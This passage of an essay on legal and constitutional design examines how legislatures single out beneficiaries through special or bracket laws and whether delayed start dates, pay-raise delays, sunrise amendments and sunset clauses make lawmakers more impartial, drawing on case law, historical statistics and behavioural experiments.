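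*Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) went further. Victims of terrorism and their families had won judgments against Iran and were trying to collect about $1.75 billion that belonged to its central bank. While the case was pending, Congress passed a law that made the money available to them and identified the assets by the lawsuit's docket number. The bank argued that Congress was doing the courts' job. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts compared the law to one declaring that a particular litigant wins. The law closely resembles what Connecticut did for the Bulls in the 1790s.

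Defenders of these decisions usually argue that sometimes only one person or company presents a problem. If Kaspersky is the only risky supplier, a law against all foreign software would hurt many harmless firms just to look impartial. That is a fair point about the harm a broader law can do. But courts that ask whether a law is punitive judge its purpose after it has passed, while a veil is supposed to make the purpose matter less.

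### General words for particular places

Legislators who are barred from naming a target can describe it instead. A 1941 Michigan bill set the salaries of probate judges in counties with between 250,000 and 300,000 people. Only Oakland County qualified. A 1961 Alabama bill gave an expense allowance to officials in counties with between 14,300 and 14,800 people, and only Bibb County fell within that range. Gamm and Kousser (2007), in *Localism and Factionalism in American State Legislatures*, treat both as special bills despite their wording.

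Texans call these "bracket bills". Texapedia gives the example of a law for counties with more than 3.3 million people, which fits only Harris County, where Houston is. Texas courts accept such a law if another county could theoretically qualify one day. The next largest, Dallas County, had 2.6 million people at the 2020 census and would have to grow by about a quarter to qualify. The class is legally open, but legislators who care about the next few years can treat it as closed. The size cut-offs in some AI statutes also raise the question of whether a legally open class is closed in practice. Vermeule's third theft statute would pass the Texas test too, since somebody else might be given the same name.

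Pennsylvania's constitution of 1874 banned many kinds of special law, and its legislature responded by sorting cities into classes by size. Philadelphia was the only city in its class, so any law for that class applied only to Philadelphia. The state's highest court accepted three classes in the 1870s, reasoning that large cities have different needs from small ones, but it rejected a later attempt to create seven. In *Appeal of Ayars* (1889) it struck down a law for cities of the fifth class, apparently aimed at Wilkes-Barre, and held that a new class was valid only if its cities had peculiarities that made separate legislation necessary. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2025), in *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties*, found only one significant evasion of the ban in the state's statutes for 1875, 1879 and 1885, which was the treatment of Philadelphia.

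Other states have been laxer. Montana's courts uphold a law if its classification is reasonable and it treats everyone in the class equally, as *Restoring Meaning to a Forgotten Provision* (2018) explains in arguing for a return to the clause's original meaning. Better Balance's memorandum *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints on Local Preemption Legislation* (2017) counts about 31 states with clauses like Missouri's and finds that courts in many states have let legislatures get round them. Whether a class is reasonable doesn't show much about who could identify its members. A population range of 14,300 to 14,800 might be reasonable for some purpose, even though a legislator from Bibb County knew it covered her county.

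Congress can favour people by name, because the bans on attainders and ex post facto laws cover only burdens. Zoldan (2017), in *The Equal Protection Component*, cites a 2013 spending law that gave $174,000 to a named individual, and argues that several parts of the Constitution together imply a principle against special legislation. Vermeule is less troubled, because equal protection limits targeted benefits, many state constitutions ban them, and people resent a loss more than a missed gain. But equal protection is a weak limit at the federal level, since courts normally accept any rational reason for a benefit.

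The Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows that a law can single out a taxpayer without naming it. The Act removed many tax breaks, but hundreds of "transition rules" let particular taxpayers keep some of the old treatment. There was a respectable reason for such rules, since companies had begun projects under the earlier law. But Congress could have protected every project under contract by a certain date. Instead, many of the rules described a single beneficiary. One covered a corporation "incorporated on June 13, 1917" with its "principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma".

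That was Phillips Petroleum. The town narrows the description to a few companies, and the date narrows it to one. The date also closes the class permanently, because no new company can be incorporated in 1917. The rule would therefore fail even the Texas test, which requires that someone else might qualify later. The Constitution allowed Congress to name Phillips Petroleum, so the disguise must have been meant to hide the company's identity from the public and other members of Congress.

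### Did the bans change what legislatures did?

Bans on laws that name their targets changed state lawmaking a great deal in the nineteenth century. Lamoreaux and Wallis estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the laws states passed early in the century applied to identified people, organisations or places. Indiana's constitution of 1851 banned many kinds of special law and required laws to be general and uniform. In the twenty years before it, private and local laws made up 80 to 90 percent of the laws Indiana passed. Afterwards they made up about 20 percent, while the share of general laws rose from about 10 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

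Pennsylvania's figures for 1868 to 1870 come from Charles Gibbons, a Republican who was campaigning for a ban. The later figures are calculated from percentages that Lamoreaux and Wallis give.

| Year | General laws | Private and local laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 81 | 1,274 |
| 1869 | 71 | 1,245 |
| 1870 | 49 | about 1,200 |
| *The new constitution takes effect in 1874* | | |
| 1875 | about 38 | about 21 |
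| 1879 | about 120 | about 53 |

Gibbons had a reason to make things look bad, and many of the earlier "general" laws contained exemptions for particular districts. Neither problem could explain a fall from more than a thousand private and local laws a year to a few dozen. Many of the private and local laws passed in 1879 repealed older special laws.

It is less clear that the ban made legislators more impartial. Before it, they approved each other's local bills without debate, because anyone who objected would put his own bills at risk. A small group could also hold up a general law until it got an exemption. When the Republicans tightened voter registration in 1868, their Philadelphia faction delayed the bill until it gave the city's party bosses control of who could vote there. After 1874, any concession had to apply to everyone in the same position, so it was harder to win a majority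 for one. This effect is closer to the restraint Jackson had in mind than to a veil that hides whom a law will affect.

The ban's origins fit the idea of impartial founders even less well. Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that Republican leaders wanted the ban in order to control their own factions, which depended on local favours. The rival factions all seem to have chosen a general rule because each was confident that it would benefit, and most were wrong. Many thought the ban would weaken Simon Cameron, the state's most powerful Republican, but it strengthened him. Once local politicians had fewer favours to hand out, government jobs mattered more, and Cameron controlled many of those.

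In *Railroads and American Institutional Change*, Mendenhall and Hall (2025) find that nearly every state restricted special laws between 1850 and 1916. They suggest that politicians had another selfish motive, which was to create and collect the profits that railways and large manufacturers had made possible. If either explanation is right, the growth of general laws isn't enough to show that legislators had become less self-interested.

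Evidence from the twentieth century suggests that a written ban on special laws is not enough to prevent them. *Broad Bills or Particularistic Policy?* (Gamm and Kousser, 2010) studied 165,000 bills from thirteen states over 120 years. In Gamm and Kousser's 2007 conference paper, bills about a specific place made up 54 percent of those introduced in Alabama in 1961, compared with 2 percent in Michigan. Alabama's constitution already restricted special laws by then, so its clause had not had the same effect as Indiana's.

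Party competition explained more of the variation. In the 2007 analysis, the predicted share of special bills was about 15 percentage points higher under an overwhelming majority, like the Republicans' 88 to 8 percent in Vermont in 1921, than under a narrow one, like their 56 to 44 percent in New York in 1961. High pay for legislators also raised the share, perhaps because members with a better job to keep want favours to show their voters. Gamm and Kousser also tested home rule, which lets cities run their own affairs, but its effect was not consistent across their models. They did not test bans on special laws.

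The link with competition fits the earlier model, in which a party behaves better when it may soon lose power. Gamm and Kousser explain it more simply, by saying that members of closely matched parties need a statewide record to run on. Their data also suggest that not every special bill is self-dealing. Of the 9,378 local bills they examined in detail, only 7 percent moved money from the state to a local body, and most of those that passed did so overwhelmingly. A bill that transfers some land to the city of Hastings, for example, may do no harm beyond wasting the legislature's time.

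### General laws with predictable victims

Legislators may know whom a law will affect even when it is genuinely general. In 1885 Pennsylvania banned the sale of any substitute for butter or cheese not made from pure milk or cream. The law named no company and anyone could have broken it, but every legislator knew that it would help dairy farmers and hurt margarine makers. The same is true of most taxes, licences and land-use rules. Gowder (2014) wrote about generality and economic class after his adviser, the philosopher Joshua Cohen, responded to an earlier account of the principle by asking "what about class?" As the novelist Anatole France observed, a law against sleeping under bridges applies to everyone, but no legislator expects to have to sleep under one.

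It can be as easy to predict whom a law will affect when it depends on wealth, region or religion as when it lists names. The same problem arises with Buchanan and Tullock's permanent coalitions. The possibility of becoming poor does little to restrain a legislator if the chance is one in a thousand and her donors want the law now.

The best reply is that generality was never likely to hide which industries or classes would gain, but it still limits favours to individual firms. Pennsylvania's legislators could side with the farmers against margarine, but the new constitution made it much harder to exempt one margarine maker whose owner had paid for their campaigns. They had to restrict the whole trade openly or leave it alone. Lamoreaux and Wallis describe the butter law as having broad support, and a majority that openly harms a small industry at least has to persuade people that the law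 is justified.

Some general classes do hide a good deal about whom a rule will affect. A legislator of forty who votes on a rule for people over seventy will probably live under it. One who sets the powers of the minority party may belong to the minority after the next election. Both classes are open, and people move into them soon enough for the legislator to care. Where movement is slower, general wording needs to be combined with a delayed start date. The losers from a tax on inherited land are predictable if it starts next year, but if it starts in forty years, it will fall on heirs who may not yet have been born.

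## Laws that take effect only after a delay

Delaying a tax on inherited land for forty years doesn't change what today's legislators know, but it keeps the tax from applying in the years they can foresee. Vermeule says a constitutional rule delaying every statute in this way would be fanciful, but he finds two narrower delays in the US Constitution, one covering legislators' pay and the other covering jobs they might take.

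### Pay rises that wait for an election

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment requires an intervening election, so a law that changes the pay of senators and representatives cannot take effect until voters have elected a new House. James Madison proposed it in 1789 with the amendments that became the Bill of Rights. Only six states ratified it at first, according to GPO (2017), the federal government's publisher. Other states ratified it between 1980 and 1992, and it became part of the Constitution in May 1992.

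Vermeule argues that voters could punish greedy legislators even without the amendment, so giving them that power does not explain it. The Constitution already makes Congress publish its proceedings, its spending laws and regular accounts, so a pay rise is one of the most visible ways for members to enrich themselves. If the drafters had meant elections to be the remedy, they should have worried more about hidden kickbacks.

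The amendment instead takes away the extra pay that members would be sure to collect before the next election. Suppose a member at the start of a two-year term has an even chance of re-election and values her seat at its salary of $174,000 a year. Voting for a $10,000 raise would annoy voters and cut her chance to 45%. If the raise starts at once, she collects an extra $20,000 this term and her expected pay from the next term falls by $8,400, leaving her $11,600 ahead. If it starts after the election, she has the same expected loss but no immediate gain to offset it.

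Vermeule makes the same point about members in marginal seats. Because they may soon lose their seats, they have the most reason to vote for an immediate pay raise and the least reason to vote for a delayed one, which may go to a rival from their own district.

Madison's stated reason for delaying congressional pay raises doesn't quite fit the amendment. He told the First Congress that a raise would have to wait for a change in the legislature, "in which case it cannot be for the particular benefit" of the members who set it. But many members win re-election and then collect the raise. To ensure that no member profited from her own vote, the amendment would have had to bar her from the next Congress or pay her the old salary if she returned. Either would have been a conflict-of-interest rule, because she would have known she would gain nothing. The delay leaves her with a chance of gaining,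 so it restrains members who may lose their seats much more than those in safe seats.

Madison also did not address the Senate. Senators serve six-year terms and about a third of them stand at each election, so most of those who vote for a raise can collect it before they face the voters again. Raises would have to wait for three elections to prevent this for every senator. Vermeule thinks the shorter wait is a compromise, since the longer one would delay reasonable changes in pay for little extra impartiality.

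The amendment requires an election between the passage of a raise and the date it takes effect. If Congress voted for a raise in December 2026, nobody could collect it until after the November 2028 election. A similar rule would have stopped New York's legislators from collecting their December 2022 raise so soon.

A formula makes the Twenty-seventh Amendment's delay easier to avoid. In 1989 Congress passed a law that adjusts members' pay every year, starting after the 1990 election. A federal appeals court held in *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994) that the yearly adjustments were not new laws, so each one did not have to wait for another election. Congress has repeatedly voted to refuse the adjustments, but members who let one go ahead know who will receive it.

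The president's salary is a clearer example. The Constitution forbids Congress to change it during a president's term. In September 1999 Congress doubled it to $400,000, starting in January 2001. Bill Clinton, who signed the law, could not run again, and the election that would decide who received the raise was more than a year away. Members of both parties could consider what the job should pay without knowing whether the next president would come from their own party.

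### Jobs that legislators create for themselves

The Emoluments Clause bars members of Congress from appointment to any federal civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during the term for which they were elected. Vermeule quotes the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who thought its purpose was to remove "any improper bias in the vote of the representative". Without the clause, a member might create a comfortable post and then take it, or support the president on an unrelated matter in return for a promise of the post.

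A permanent ban on taking such offices would have served that purpose better, although members could still have found places for their friends and relatives. One early proposal at the 1787 convention would have kept legislators out of every federal office during their terms and for up to a year afterward. Other delegates feared this would discourage able and ambitious people from entering Congress. Madison's "middle ground" covered only new or better-paid offices, and only until the member's term ended.

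Vermeule reads what was left of the clause as a delay. Suppose a president promises a representative that she can run a new agency if she votes to create it. She could have the job within weeks if the clause didn't make her wait until her term ends. If she has lost her seat by then, the president no longer needs her vote and may prefer to offer the job to someone who still has a vote. The president may also have lost office, or a new Senate may refuse to confirm her. The promise is therefore worth much less to her when she votes on the agency.

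The wait ends with the legislator's term and has no minimum length, so its effect depends on when she votes. A senator who votes in her first month must wait almost six years. A representative who votes in the December after an election already knows who won, and she may be eligible in January. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment's wording, which requires a House election to take place before a law takes effect, would have closed this gap.

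Congress has also found a way round the clause's rule on pay. If the president wants to appoint a senator to a post whose salary rose during the senator's term, Congress lowers the salary to its old level. Lawyers call this the Saxbe fix, after William Saxbe, a senator Richard Nixon chose as attorney general in 1973. Congress did the same for Hillary Clinton before she became secretary of state in 2009.

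Scholars dispute whether the fix is constitutional, since the pay did rise during the senator's term and a later cut doesn't change that. But it guards fairly well against self-interest, because a senator who expects Congress to use it knows she can't collect the raise she is voting for during her term. This removes an uncertain gain, much like paying returning members of Congress their old salary. The fix doesn't allow a senator to be appointed to an office created during her term, because the clause bars such appointments whatever the salary. The clause has also never stopped a president from rewarding a vote with an existing post whose pay has not changed.

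### Reforms that start after the next few elections

Vermeule explains that the Constitution's clause on the slave trade only superficially resembles other delayed laws, because its delay ended on a fixed date. The clause prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and another clause prevented anyone from amending it before then. Congress passed its ban in 1807, when members could see exactly who would gain and who would lose. A delay hides these stakes only if it begins when legislators decide, so that there is always a gap between the vote and its effects. With a fixed date, legislators can eliminate the gap by waiting until just before that date to vote.

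The slave trade clause also did little to hide from the delegates of 1787 whom it would affect. It protected the trade for the first twenty years, the period that slaveholders and slave traders could foresee best. A delay is supposed to keep that period out of the bargain, but here the delegates were bargaining over it.

Some scholars want to use delays to make constitutional reform possible again. In *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015) propose "sunrise amendments", which would take effect only after a long delay. They argue that legislators who cannot expect to gain or lose from an amendment would vote more impartially. They identify six instances of sunrise lawmaking in the US Constitution. They think several of these show that a delay can make government more democratic, but that at least one shows that separating a decision from its effects can do serious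 harm. Fagan builds on their argument in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* and adds that another kind of timing rule can also help break a deadlock.

The Twenty-Second Amendment, which stops anyone from being elected president more than twice, shows how a delay can hide whom a law will affect. Republicans pushed it through Congress in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt had beaten them in four straight presidential elections. It exempted Harry Truman, the Democrat then in office, so the vote did not decide whether he could stay. The first president it kept from running again was Dwight Eisenhower, a popular Republican, which nobody in Congress could have known in 1947.

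The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in January 1920, a year after the states ratified it, but the delay did not hide who would lose from Prohibition. Brewers were as sure to lose in 1920 as in 1919. The year gave them time to close down or find other business.

Sanford Levinson, a constitutional scholar, wanted a much longer wait. He thinks the Constitution is undemocratic, mainly because every state has two senators whatever its population and because the Electoral College can make the loser of the popular vote president. *Constitutional Reform Transformed* (Graber, 2022) recounts that Levinson first presented reform as a project for both parties. No change would take effect for at least a decade, so the people writing the new rules would not know whether those rules would benefit them.

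That hope did not last. Graber says that the Constitution's most serious democratic failings favour white, rural states, which has helped Republicans and will probably go on helping them. Reform has therefore become a progressive cause. Even with a ten-year delay, rule-makers can predict which party will be strong in Wyoming, though not who will be president. In the worked model, a delay that short also had little effect when power rarely changed hands.

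The advantage can eventually change sides. During Reconstruction, equal representation in the Senate gave extra power to the antislavery states of New England, and Democrats complained bitterly. Graber adds that Hayes would not have become president in 1877 if thinly populated Colorado had not just become a state. But if an advantage takes generations to change sides, a delay long enough to hide who will benefit would postpone the reform until after its supporters have died.

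Graber also objects to the reforms themselves. He argues that a written constitution is useful because it stops the party in power from changing electoral rules whenever that would help it. A ten-year delay partly answers this objection, because the party could not use its new rules at the next election. His claim that constitutions soon go out of date is harder to answer. He thinks that the Constitution of 1787 was outdated by 1798, and that the one remade after the Civil War had collapsed by 1876. If he is right, most of the period in which a reform would be useful may pass before a ten-year delay ends.

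A delay works better for judgeships, because the president chooses the judges and the presidency changes hands often. Fagan and Levmore (2017), in *Legislative sunrises*, give the example of an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election. Either party might get to fill them, so each has some reason to consider how many judges the courts need.

In 2024 Congress came close to creating judgeships before anyone knew which president would fill them. In August the Senate passed, without objection, a bill to add more than sixty in stages over about ten years. The House did not pass it until December. By then Donald Trump had won the election and would fill the first group. Most House Democrats opposed the bill, and President Biden vetoed it. Agreement broke down once everyone knew who would fill the first judgeships, even though nobody knew who would fill those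 planned for 2029 and later.

### A bargain between rich and poor

A delay might also help people agree on redistribution. Porat and Yadlin (2005), in *Promoting Consensus in Society Through Deferred-Implementation Agreements*, start from the premise that the rich will often refuse to share their wealth now because the poor cannot offer them enough in return. They argue that, under certain conditions, an agreement to share can win wide support only if it takes effect after a set number of years. One reason is that the rich may have become poor by then and would receive the money. The other is that some of the cost will fall on people who are not parties to the agreement.

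Only the first of these is a veil effect, and it requires more than the possibility of changing places. Suppose half of a society earns $100,000 a year and the other half earns $20,000, and the agreement would move $20,000 a year from each rich person to each poor one. Each year, a rich person has a 2% chance of changing places with a poor one. The longer the delay, the closer her chance of being poor when the agreement starts gets to a half, but it never exceeds a half. If she cares only about her average income, a longer delay therefore shrinks her expected loss but cannot turn it into a gain.

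She also needs some shared gain, which most likely comes from money mattering more to people who have little of it. If each doubling of income is worth the same to her, she gains a whole doubling from the transfer if she is poor and loses about a third of one if she is rich. She should then accept the transfer if her chance of being poor is above 24%. At 2% a year, that chance passes 24% after 17 years. She agrees because the scheme insures her, and she has to take both positions seriously because she might end up in either.

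If people change places a tenth as often, the delay has to be 167 years, and she will be dead long before then. If she still agrees to a fifty-year delay, it is probably because she has noticed that the burden will fall on somebody else. One way to test her motive is to ask whether she would still agree if she knew that she and her descendants would stay rich. She would change her mind if she had agreed because the delay hid her family's future position from her, but not if she had agreed because strangers would bear the burden.

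The difference matters because a person who will neither pay nor receive has no selfish reason to prefer a good scheme to a bad one. When the partial stake and the shared gain are both close to zero, a legislator may base her vote on what it will get her today, such as applause or a donation.

Porat and Yadlin also defend the second reason, arguing that it may be efficient and fair to move costs to future generations and to others who should eventually benefit from the agreement. That is plausible if the same people pay and benefit, as when grandchildren pay a tax that funds their own schools. It is much less plausible if one group of grandchildren pays and the benefit goes to another group, or to their grandparents. Fagan and Levmore call this last arrangement "a recipe for inefficient legislation". Their example is government borrowing, which gives voters the spending now and postpones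 the cost. Borrowing differs in this way from a true sunrise clause, which postpones the benefits as well as the costs.

*Far-Future Commitments as a Policy Consensus Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, openly relies on the second motive. It proposes passing reforms that start in a hundred years, because most of today's politicians will be dead by then and so will not be voting against their own interests. One of its examples is a tax on the value of land, which economists tend to like and landowners do not. The post argues that a tax so far off would have almost no effect on house prices today. If investors discount the future at 5% a year, a tax that took all the rent from land after a century would lower the price of land now by less than 1%. With a delay of fifty years, which the post's author came to prefer, the price would fall by about 9%. Today's landowners would still bear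 some of the cost, because buyers would pay less for land with a tax on the way.

Agreements of this kind are rare. Porat and Yadlin attribute this mainly to the parties' fear that later generations will refuse to carry out the agreements, but believe suitable safeguards would make refusal less likely.

### A higher pension age

Most delayed laws mix the two motives. In 1983, for example, the US Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. The change began with people born in 1938, who were at most 45 when it passed. It applied fully to people born in 1960 or later, who were 23 or younger.

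A sixty-year-old voter knew in 1983 that the change would cost her nothing, and a twenty-year-old knew that it would affect her if she lived long enough. A longer delay would have changed the cutoff age, but voters could have identified it just as easily. People born in a given year form a closed class, so no delay could have hidden which generations would pay.

The delay did hide which members of a generation would lose most from the higher pension age. A man of 23 could not be sure whether at 65 he would be a lawyer happy to go on working or a roofer with a ruined back, for whom the change is much worse. If Congress had applied it at once, roofers and lawyers of 64 would have known exactly how it would affect them. The delay only partly hid this from young voters, since many could already guess what sort of work they would do, and it exempted older voters. How impartial such a law is therefore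 depends on who decides. If most of the votes come from people over 45, it looks more like a burden they are imposing on their children.

An older voter's support may have more generous motives. She may want the pension system to stay solvent for her children, and she may think it cruel to change the rules for people who are about to retire. A commenter on the LessWrong post takes the second point further, arguing that abolishing state pensions tomorrow would be madness, but that telling everyone under 35 they will never get one at least gives them time to plan. This is a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't depend on a veil, because it would apply equally if everyone knew exactly who was going to lose.

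The reverse arrangement, with costs now and benefits later, is hard to win support for. *Does Timing Matter?* describes an experiment in which Americans read about a plan to repair Social Security's finances at an immediate and widespread cost. The researchers varied when the benefits would arrive, and support fell as the delay grew. Impatience does not seem to have been the main reason.

### Why people back policies that start later

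Psychologists have tested whether people become more public-spirited when a policy starts later. *Future lock-in* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) studied choices that people think they should make but do not want to. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) describes how the researchers selected policies that posed this conflict. For some policies, they asked participants how strongly they felt they should support the policy and how strongly they wanted to, and kept it if the first feeling was much stronger. For others, they explained the conflict and asked participants whether the policy was a "should" or a "want" option.

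Researchers studied support for five policies. One raised the price of petrol to reduce pollution, and another limited fishing, which would make seafood more expensive. Two increased the participant's own savings or donations to charity. The last moved the participant's employer to a more profitable region where the participant would not want to live. In the petrol study, half of the participants read that the law would start as soon as possible, and half read that it would start in a few years. More people in the second group supported it. *Help People Do the Right Thing*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports the same pattern across four studies with more than 900 participants.

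The researchers explain this by saying that people think about distant events in terms of their purpose and near ones in terms of their details. People would see a petrol tax due in two years as a way to reduce pollution, but one due next week as making a trip to the filling station more expensive. The researchers measured how participants were thinking about the petrol policy and found that this accounted for part of the effect. They could also produce the effect without changing the structure of the choice.

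This could be a kind of impartiality, since people thinking about clean air are attending to a benefit that everyone shares, as a veil is meant to make them do. But it did not come from a veil, because most participants who drove could expect to still be driving in two years and would have known that they would pay the higher price. Only the policy of moving the employer left much doubt about who would bear the burden, since a participant might have changed jobs before the move.

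A simpler explanation is that people dislike immediate costs much more than later ones. Milkman and colleagues cite an experiment in which most people preferred $50 now to $100 in six months, but preferred $100 in eighteen months to $50 in twelve. They describe a model by the economist David Laibson that fits this pattern. In a simplified version, a person gives full weight to costs and benefits today and half weight to all later ones. Suppose a policy costs her 10 when it starts and brings her a single benefit of 15 one year later. If it starts today, she values it at −10 + 7.5, or −2.5, and opposes it. If it starts in two years, she values it at −5 + 7.5, or 2.5, and supports it. The delay changes her vote even though she knows she will bear the same cost herself.

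With Laibson's discounting, delay can also help by making people fairer to their own future selves, which is different from making them fairer to a rival. The worked model does not have this effect because it discounted every year at the same rate.

People show the same tendency where no rival is involved. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found, in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, that customers of an online grocer who ordered further ahead spent less and chose more vegetables and less ice cream. In another study that Milkman and colleagues describe, a charity asked its monthly donors to give more. Those whose increase would begin in two months raised their donations by 32% more than those whose increase would begin in one. The extra month is very unlikely to have made donors less sure who would be paying.

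The best evidence on taxes also suggests that people like delay mainly because it postpones the cost. Silvi and Padilla Rosa (2023), in *A tragedy of the horizons?*, asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to vote on hypothetical carbon taxes. Some taxes would start at once and others in three or six years, and each participant saw an estimate of what the tax would cost a household with her income. Other things being equal, a three-year delay raised approval by 7 percentage points and a six-year delay by 9.

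Silvi and Padilla Rosa measured each person's patience separately. More impatient people were less likely to support a tax and favoured taxes that started in six years, and differences in patience explained a large part of the preference for delay. Returning the revenue to citizens as a dividend offset that preference. This suggests that delay appealed to people because it postponed a cost, part of which the dividend cancelled, rather than because it made them think impartially about the climate.

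In *Beware Commitment*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more cynically that people have always found it easy to be idealistic about distant choices, because they could look good now and act selfishly when the time came. On this view, support for a policy that starts in two years is partly a way to look good. These experiments cannot rule this out, because the participants were not passing real laws. A legislator whose vote will bind her has more reason to think about what happens when the law starts, unless she expects to be gone by then.

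### Deciding for people who cannot vote yet

Legislators who pass a law that starts in forty years may never have to answer to the people who live under it. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal treat this as the main objection to sunrise amendments. A generation that makes law only for its successors avoids the accountability that normally restrains legislators and makes their decisions legitimate. Without that accountability, legislators have less reason to be careful, even though the delay also removes their selfish motives.

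People objected to laws that bind later generations long before sunrise clauses existed. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, quote the American lexicographer Noah Webster, who wrote that his generation had as little authority over future ones "as we have over a nation in Asia". A French declaration of rights from the revolutionary period likewise denied that one generation could subject later ones to its laws. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, discusses the modern argument that people disagree so deeply about values that today's majority should always be free to change the law.

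Critics who object to any constitution that is hard to amend have a stronger case against a sunrise amendment, because the delay means its drafters may never live under it. People who write an ordinary constitution must live under it for a while, so they share in the damage if they write it badly.

An alternative to delaying a law is to leave the decision to later legislators. Ginsburg and Dixon examined 981 national constitutions and found that 579 (59%) explicitly left at least one of 120 issues to ordinary law. This respects the wishes of later generations and lets them use information that the drafters did not have. But some of that information is about who will gain from a rule. Legislators who set electoral rules just before an election know much more than the drafters did about both the country and their own chances of winning.

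Herz-Roiphe and Grewal answer the objection by arguing that sunrise amendments should make only "democracy-enhancing" reforms, which increase the ability of future generations to govern themselves. Lowering the voting age in twenty years' time would pass this test because more people could then vote, but a cap on government spending that began then would fail because it would take a decision away from future generations. Redistribution and pension changes would not obviously pass either, however well a delay might hide who would pay for them.

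The limit is sensible, but politicians will disagree about what falls within it. Levinson thinks that abolishing the Electoral College would make the country much more democratic. Graber sees very little difference in legitimacy between a president who won 52% of the two-party vote and one who won 48%. If one party expects to benefit from the Electoral College for decades, its members have a selfish reason to agree with Graber, and the other party's members have a selfish reason to agree with Levinson. Whoever decides what counts as democratic then also needs to be kept from knowing which party the decision will help.

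Binding successors may be fairer if the people who do it also give something up. Halali and Perez (2025) ran experiments in which one generation could commit later ones to go on cooperating. Many participants did so even though they had to give something up, which is hard to explain as an attempt to shift the burden to later generations. Fagan and Levmore similarly think that sunrise laws are best when the people who pass them bear some of the burden now. That sacrifice is some evidence that they believe in the policy, although they are not behind a veil, since they know it will burden them.

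An ordinary statute with a delayed start is easier to defend as democratic because a later legislature can repeal it before it takes effect, but that also makes it less reliable. A constitutional amendment is harder to undo but needs a very broad coalition. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a coalition large enough to amend the constitution could usually pass the reform as an ordinary law that takes effect at once.

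## Laws that expire, and decisions meant to last

In July 1798 the Federalist Party controlled the US presidency and both houses of Congress, and it passed the Sedition Act, which made false and malicious attacks on the president or Congress a crime. The Act did not protect the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. It ran only until 3 March 1801 (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*), the last day of President John Adams's term. Jefferson won the next election, but the Act expired before he took office, so he could not use it against Federalist newspapers.

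Without the end date, the Federalists would have had to consider what their rivals might do with such a law. As in the worked model, the sunset clause limited the law to years the majority could foresee. The 2030 expiry in Virginia's redistricting amendment raises the suspicion that it does the same. But an end date also creates a later decision about renewal, which may fall to a majority that nobody can predict when the law passes.

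### Who will decide on renewal

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that laws without an end date keep interest groups behind something like a veil, because the groups cannot tell exactly who will gain or lose in the distant future. An end date makes the winners easier to identify, and a group can be sure of using the benefit it lobbies for. This argument seems right about the first vote on a law.

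The need for renewal can have the opposite effect when a law favours one party's supporters. It didn't in the airtime example because the tilted rule favoured whoever was in power. Suppose a party wants an eight-year subsidy for its own voters and has an even chance of being out of power when the law comes up for renewal. A greedy version pays them 10 a year, and the party's rivals would let it lapse. A modest version pays them 6 a year and gives the rivals' voters enough that either party would renew it, so the party's own voters get 48 over the eight years. If the law comes up for renewal after one year, the greedy version pays them 10 for certain and has an even chance of paying another 70, an average of 45, so the party does better with the modest version. If the law comes up after four years, the greedy version pays an average of 60, and the party chooses that.

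So an early end date can moderate a law if an election comes before that date. But a majority usually picks the date itself, and this one would pick four years, or no end date at all. Gersen argues that people in power should avoid temporary laws when majorities are unstable, since a later majority with different aims will get to reconsider them. Kysar similarly doubts that legislators' procedural rules keep them behind a veil, because legislators can change or evade those rules when it suits them.

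The Constitution does limit army appropriations to two years, the length of a House term. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that an army large enough to threaten liberty would therefore need the support of one legislature after another, not just a passing alliance. Gersen is only partly persuaded, because a later Congress could repeal a plainly harmful law anyway, and legislators may look less carefully at a renewal than at a new law. Elbridge Gerry had already answered the point about repeal in the First Congress, during a debate over an end date for import duties. He said that the president or a single house can block the repeal of a permanent law, whereas either can end an expiring law by refusing to renew it.

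### Why legislators set end dates anyway

Most of the case for sunsets is unrelated to hiding stakes. Gersen mainly argues that legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. He recommends temporary laws particularly after a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate a new risk. Congress can then act at once and decide on a long-term policy after the fear subsides. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, it set many provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance and policing law, to expire at the end of 2005.

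The experiment can mislead, though. If Congress suspended the tax on capital gains for a year, investors would rush to sell before the tax came back, making a permanent cut look far more powerful than it would be. Legislators can also ignore what they learn. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress kept extending despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But renewal isn't automatic. Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. About half the states adopted sunset laws from 1976 onwards, mostly to force reviews of government agencies. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study which found that these laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice.

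End dates also make compromise easier. Opponents of a three-year law have less reason to fight it, because they can try to block its renewal instead, which is easier than repealing a permanent law. Gersen therefore thinks a temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass at first than a permanent one. But its supporters need a second majority to renew it, and he finds no general answer to which kind of law takes more effort in total.

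Gersen and Kysar disagree most about lobbyists. Gersen points out that a lobbyist who misleads legislators about a temporary law must face them again at renewal, when they can punish him. He also expects an interest group to pay less for a shorter benefit, so legislators do not necessarily gain overall by selling it in instalments. Kysar thinks they do gain. American law limits how much a donor can give at one time, so several small deals can bring in more than one large one. The threat of expiry is also more believable than a threat of repeal, because expiry requires no votes. She quotes a member of Congress explaining why he would not make a set of temporary tax breaks permanent: "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" One of these breaks, a credit for research spending, had by then been temporary for almost thirty years. That is hard to explain as learning, and nobody was behind a veil, since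 the companies seeking each renewal already knew they would claim the credit.

### A prosecutor for whoever is president

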